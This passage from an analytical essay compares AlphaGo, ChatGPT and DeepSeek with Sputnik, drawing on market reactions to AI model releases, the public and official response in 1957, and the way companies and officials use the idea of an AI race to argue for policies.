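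*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the AGI explanation look weaker still. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models like OpenAI's but rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones, and the combined effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use much the same technology, and Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved in similar ways around both kinds of release. If investors were reacting to the approach of AGI, yields should have moved in the same direction each time. Björkegren thinks investors may care about who will profit from AI, but he allows that the release dates may have coincided with other news.

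### Does money inform expectations or inflate them?

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was itself arguably some reason for other people to raise their expectations of AI. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2019 and built the supercomputers that trained its models, so it knew much more about them than a newspaper reader did. It also stood to lose billions if it was wrong.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is weak evidence that AGI is near. The investment made sense if chatbots would improve Microsoft's software and take customers from Google, which could be true even if AGI is a century away. Microsoft was therefore about as likely to invest whether AGI was near or distant, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. According to Olson, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also dismissed the pursuit of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", which is another reason not to treat the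 investment as a sign that AGI is near.

Olson takes the opposite view, arguing that commercial competition has pushed aside the idealistic aims that OpenAI and DeepMind began with. She also says AGI is so vaguely defined that the people trying to build it don't agree on what it is. Hassabis speaks of software that performs "at human level", while Altman speaks of outperforming humans. A company can therefore present almost any new product as progress towards AGI, and it has good reasons to, since the prospect of AGI attracts investors and staff. She expects that a company claiming to have built AGI would use the claim as a competitive advantage and raise its prices.

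This can't be the full explanation, because the talk of AGI came before the money. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with AGI as its objective, and once described the plan as "solving intelligence, and then using that to solve everything else". The company was still open about this ambition after AlphaGo. Even when it announced its work on cooling data centres in July 2016, it said they were complicated enough to need a "general intelligence framework". DeepMind had a famous success to point to, and Google to help publicise it. Yet researchers' forecasts didn't move in 2016, as they should have if such talk were enough to inflate expectations.

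Someone who shares Olson's view could reply that DeepMind, a single laboratory with a rich parent company, had little to gain from persuading anyone. After ChatGPT, several companies were competing for the same investors and customers, and each had a reason to say that its models would soon do much more. This probably explains why people heard so much about AGI from 2023 onwards. But these companies could also show people a chatbot that answered almost any question, which made the claim easier to believe than it had been from a company with a Go program.

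China is a good test of both arguments, because investment followed AlphaGo there but general AI did not become a policy goal. The investors may have been well informed, but about face recognition and similar products. The start-ups also had good reason to exaggerate, but a company selling cameras to the police gains more by exaggerating how well its cameras recognise faces than by talking about AGI. Money seems to amplify whatever idea the product already suggests. ChatGPT suggested general intelligence, so companies selling chatbots had reason to promote that idea.

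Investment can also justify earlier forecasts by paying for faster progress, whatever shareholders believe. The Chinese boom of 2017 mostly paid for specialised systems, so it gave forecasters much less reason to change their dates. But this reasoning can't explain why Metaculus forecasts moved sharply earlier in April 2022, because heavy investment in chatbots had not yet begun.

### Why the second shock kept going

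DeepMind could retire AlphaGo in May 2017 because nobody was paying for it. A company that sells subscriptions can't do that. Its customers can leave for a better model at the end of the month, so it has to keep releasing new ones. Each release needs more computing power, which the company pays for with revenue or money from investors who expect more revenue. DeepMind's costs also doubled after AlphaGo, but they depended on how much one parent company was willing to lose.

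The public therefore saw only a few AlphaGo matches, but a new chatbot every few weeks. The 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied average about one every five and a half weeks for three years, and they counted releases from only four laboratories. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2022 and dismissed it as a toy would soon have had a newer chatbot to try, which might have changed their mind.

Investors also kept reacting to new releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at 29 releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Around those dates, shares that tended to rise with the use of AI did better than shares that didn't. Investors apparently kept finding that models were better, or more profitable, than they had assumed. If they had worked out everything that mattered about AI in December 2022, later releases should have made no difference on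 average.

The rally soon included Google, which investors had at first seen as a likely loser. The UCLA Anderson Review noted this after Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had gained 150%. On 12 January 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, became the fourth company to be worth $4 trillion. The Asia Business Daily's *Alphabet Surpasses $4 Trillion Market Cap* links the last part of that rise to Apple's decision to use Google's Gemini model in Siri.

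Alphabet's gains have not calmed investors' worries about its place in AI. In June 2026 the company lost about $225 billion in value when John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left. Sárosi (2026), in *Égett a pénz a Google-nél*, connects the fall to fears that Google was losing the competition for leading researchers. By late August, Vedomosti's *Рыночная стоимость Alphabet упала почти на $700 млрд* (2026) put the total loss since May at $692 billion and attributed it to the same general worry.

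| Date | News | Change in Alphabet's value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Error in Bard's advertisement | –$100 billion in a day |
| May 2023 | New AI tools | +$160 billion within days |
| June 2026 | Jumper's departure | –$225 billion |
| May to August 2026 | Doubts about Google's position in AI | –$692 billion |

The June loss is part of the larger one, and other news must have contributed to a fall that lasted three months. Still, the loss after Jumper's departure was about 375 times what Google paid for DeepMind in 2014. Investors now think a lot of money depends on which company has the best models. That is mostly a judgement about Google's rivals, and Alphabet's shares could fall just as far if every investor thought AGI was near but expected another company to build it.

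## Is Sputnik a good comparison for either event?

AlphaGo's effect on China resembles Sputnik's effect on the United States fairly closely, partly because Sputnik caused less public panic than people now remember. ChatGPT is a reasonable match in China but a poor one in the United States, because an American company made it. Goertzel, however, wanted "Sputnik moment" to mean a demonstration that persuades people AGI is feasible. By that definition, ChatGPT in the United States is the best match and AlphaGo in China is the worst.

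### What happened in 1957

Sputnik 1 weighed 184 pounds and did little except send radio beeps as it circled the Earth every 96 minutes. The rocket was more worrying, because one that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Wilkinson finds in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that within 48 hours the American press was treating the launch as evidence of Soviet missile superiority.

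The launch did not surprise the US government. *Bad Idea*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes CIA estimates that the Soviet Union would probably orbit a satellite by the end of 1957. Begley's *The Real Sputnik Story* says the Soviets had also announced their plans to go into space at least 20 times since 1951. President Eisenhower had even chosen a Navy satellite project over a more advanced Army one, knowing it would take a year longer, because he wanted the satellite to look scientific rather than military.

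The Soviet lead was smaller than the headlines suggested. CSIS considers the American and Soviet satellite programmes level at the time. In December 1957 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told him that American missile progress was "impressive", though the United States was probably behind because it had started later.

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Donald Michael, a social psychologist who went through the polls at a Washington seminar a year after the launch. The seminar's record, International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), gives these figures:

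- 46% of one sample thought the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 13% thought it had fallen dangerously behind.
- About half of the people Gallup asked were surprised by the satellite.
- 65% of a Minnesota sample thought their country could launch a satellite of its own within 30 days.
- After two months, an estimated 4% of Americans had seen either of the first two Sputniks.

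The Minnesotans were too hopeful: in the first American attempt to launch a satellite, on 6 December, the rocket rose a few feet and exploded. Michael concluded that any "trauma" had happened in Washington, where officials judged the public mood from the newspapers.

He may have gone slightly too far, since 49% of that first sample did think their country was behind. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), an informal analysis written less than two weeks after the launch, also concluded that Americans widely accepted Soviet claims of superiority. Wilkinson quotes a lot of fearful newspaper coverage, but thinks the media largely created the crisis and finds that some readers wrote in to object. The polls are patchy, but still show what most people thought better than front pages do.

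Many people in Washington found the launch useful. Michael noted much "personal axe-grinding" among officials and commentators. Democratic candidates later campaigned on a "missile gap" that did not exist. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, scientists who wanted a public, civilian space programme got one when NASA was formed in October 1958. The government also created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to guard against further technological surprises. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which offered loans to students of engineering and foreign languages. Funding for the National Science Foundation tripled in a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*.

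### Four tests

This history suggests four tests for a Sputnik moment: a rival achieves something, the achievement reveals a gap, the public notices, and the state mobilises. Mass panic can't be one of the tests, because Sputnik probably didn't cause it.

| Event | A rival did it | It revealed a gap | The public noticed | The state mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, United States | Yes | Yes, a small one | Yes, mostly calmly | Yes, within a year |
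| AlphaGo, China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but planning came first |
| AlphaGo, South Korea | An ally's company | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes, within days |
| ChatGPT, China | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in stages |
| ChatGPT, United States | No | No | Yes | Partly, against China |

In late 2017, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (Allen) argued that Sputnik had frightened Americans by showing that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry mattered, and that AlphaGo had taught China the same two things about AI. But it was harder to see from Go that AI mattered. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a missile, whereas a Go program has no military use, so somebody had to explain why AlphaGo was a sign of anything beyond Go. The gap in Go also closed quickly. *CHINA.AI* (De Seta, 2020), which calls the Seoul match a "quasi-Sputnik moment",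 notes that a program from the Chinese company Tencent beat Ke Jie in January 2018, eight months after AlphaGo did.

Google's figure of 60 million online viewers is about 4% of China's population, and about 4% of Americans had seen a Sputnik. Chinese engineers had started work on a national AI programme before the match, but this doesn't spoil the comparison, because the United States had also started work on a satellite before Sputnik.

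South Korea had the strongest public reaction and the fastest official one. But Google is from the United States, South Korea's main ally, and nobody in Seoul expected an attack. The trillion-won pledge raised planned research spending by about 42%, which was modest compared with the American response to Sputnik in 1958.

ChatGPT came from a clearer rival. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips only the month before. Beijing's response built up over several years. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes city vouchers that typically cover 30–60% of the cost of renting computing power to train models, a practice encouraged nationally from December 2023. A State Council plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI in six areas, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often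 as the previous plan. However, much of this came after DeepSeek's success, and a national scheme to send computing work to China's energy-rich west began in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT was only part of the cause.

In the United States, ChatGPT fails the first two tests because an American company made it, so it didn't put the country behind a rival. Google could fall behind OpenAI, and its "code red" was a Sputnik moment for one company. The US government did act, but against China, and its chip restrictions predated ChatGPT. Bhide (2025) reports that in spring 2024 a bipartisan group of senators called for $32 billion a year in "emergency" spending on non-defence AI, supposedly to compete with China.

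### Goertzel's test gives a different order

Goertzel's kind of Sputnik moment needs no rival, and LessWrong's entry on the term adds that it needn't lead to state funding either.

AlphaGo did worst on this test in China, where it does best on the other four. Chinese officials' advisers told them general AI was a long way off. Even Kai-Fu Lee thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. In South Korea, some of the people interviewed after the match dreaded a machine that would surpass them, but the government didn't plan for one. ChatGPT led the Politburo to mention "general AI" in a readout, though it is unclear what the Politburo meant by the term.

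The Sputnik comparison is strongest for the United States. After ChatGPT's release, senior members of the Biden administration grew increasingly concerned about AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The idea spread in policy circles that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first. But Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

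Sputnik was much more conclusive than either program, because putting a satellite in orbit proved that it could be done. AlphaGo and ChatGPT were not AGI, so people had to infer what they implied about it, and well-informed people disagreed.

### Who uses the label

Kai-Fu Lee's venture capital fund, Sinovation Ventures, dates from 2009 and has invested in more than 300 companies, many of them in AI, so a book describing an unstoppable Chinese AI boom was good for his business. But the two professors who advised the government had already made the comparison in 2017, the year before his book came out.

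Allen was also trying to influence policy when he said that China had had a Sputnik moment. He wanted the US government to act as if it had had one itself, and he complained that the Trump administration was cutting research budgets.

In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) studied Chinese talk about AI through policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She argues that international investors and the Chinese state, which wants AI for economic development, describe AI in much the same way. In practice, the politics of AI varies more, depending on state policy, the economics of the industry and what the people involved do. This helps explain why the phrase "Sputnik moment" caught on. Investors could use it to raise money and officials could use it to justify programmes without showing that AlphaGo had changed anything in Guiyang.

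### How the race reached Washington

According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 AI plan. If AlphaGo contributed to that plan, then a publicity match by an American-owned company indirectly contributed to American fears about China.

Companies soon used this fear to seek government money and argue against restrictions. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Such arguments became routine after ChatGPT. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023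 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries, and that several senators adopted their claim that lightly regulated AI protects American values.

Companies use the AI race to argue for opposite policies, so appealing to it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Anthropic says America must restrict chip exports to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them.

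Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose research with several colleagues underlies Transformer's article, goes further, saying in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Transformer has interests of its own, but some of them conflict with the account it published. It had reason to leave out the role of the organisations that it says shaped Biden's China policy, because its main funder is one of them.

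Critics of the race story have good evidence about China's past priorities, but those can change. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promised to explore paths to general AI, and according to American Affairs there are new signs that party officials take superintelligence seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. As a precedent, the outcry in the American press convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2, according to Scientific American.

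### DeepSeek

On 26 January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen posted that DeepSeek's new model, R1, was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). The next day, US shares lost more than $1 trillion and President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025). Andreessen's firm had paid for a campaign against a Californian AI safety bill, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Rampell (2025), a partner at the firm, admitted in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that the analogy was "a bit imprecise".

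DeepSeek passes the first and third tests easily, since it came from a rival and its app topped the download charts. The second is doubtful. Alice Han notes in *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* (Engelsberg Ideas) that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks at a fraction of the price, but seemed less capable on other tasks. It showed that the American lead was smaller than assumed, which is less alarming than having no lead. Han suggests that historians may pick AlphaGo in 2016 as the true Sputnik moment. On the fourth test, the $500 billion Stargate programme of AI data centres can't count as a response, because the White House had announced it the week before and the money was private. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* concludes that DeepSeek was not a turning point. Malik (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*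 that the comparison reveals more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek.

Prominent Americans had already used the label for Chinese high-speed trains, 5G networks and hypersonic missiles. A contributor to Goldkorn's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?*, an online discussion among China specialists, worries that each use weakens the term and makes a serious response less likely. Another calls DeepSeek an "attention failure", because the company had published its methods and hardly anyone in the United States had read them. The same contributor contrasts this with the supposedly secret Soviet programme of 1957, but the Soviets had repeatedly announced their satellite, so the two cases are more alike than the contrast suggests.

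The label is still in use. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) says today's Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. Eleven days later, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the phrase as a product of "Cold War mentality" and said DeepSeek's technology was for everyone's benefit. Chinese investors had been happy with the comparison when China was catching up.

### Can a self-serving label be accurate?

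*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications along with policy documents. Many critics argued that the cold war narrative serves technology firms and defence contractors, but some also accepted that it rests partly on genuine security concerns.

The politicians who wanted more money for missiles after Sputnik were right that the Soviet rocket could carry a warhead, but those who said a few years later that the Soviets had deployed more missiles than the United States were wrong. Both groups had much the same motive, so their claims had to be checked against evidence such as missile counts. Lee's claim about AlphaGo holds up fairly well against similar evidence, because the State Council acknowledged in its own plan that China was behind, although Chinese enthusiasm for AI did not start overnight. Altman's claim that China had an AI Manhattan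 Project does not hold up, since China's published AI policy that year concentrated on specialised systems.
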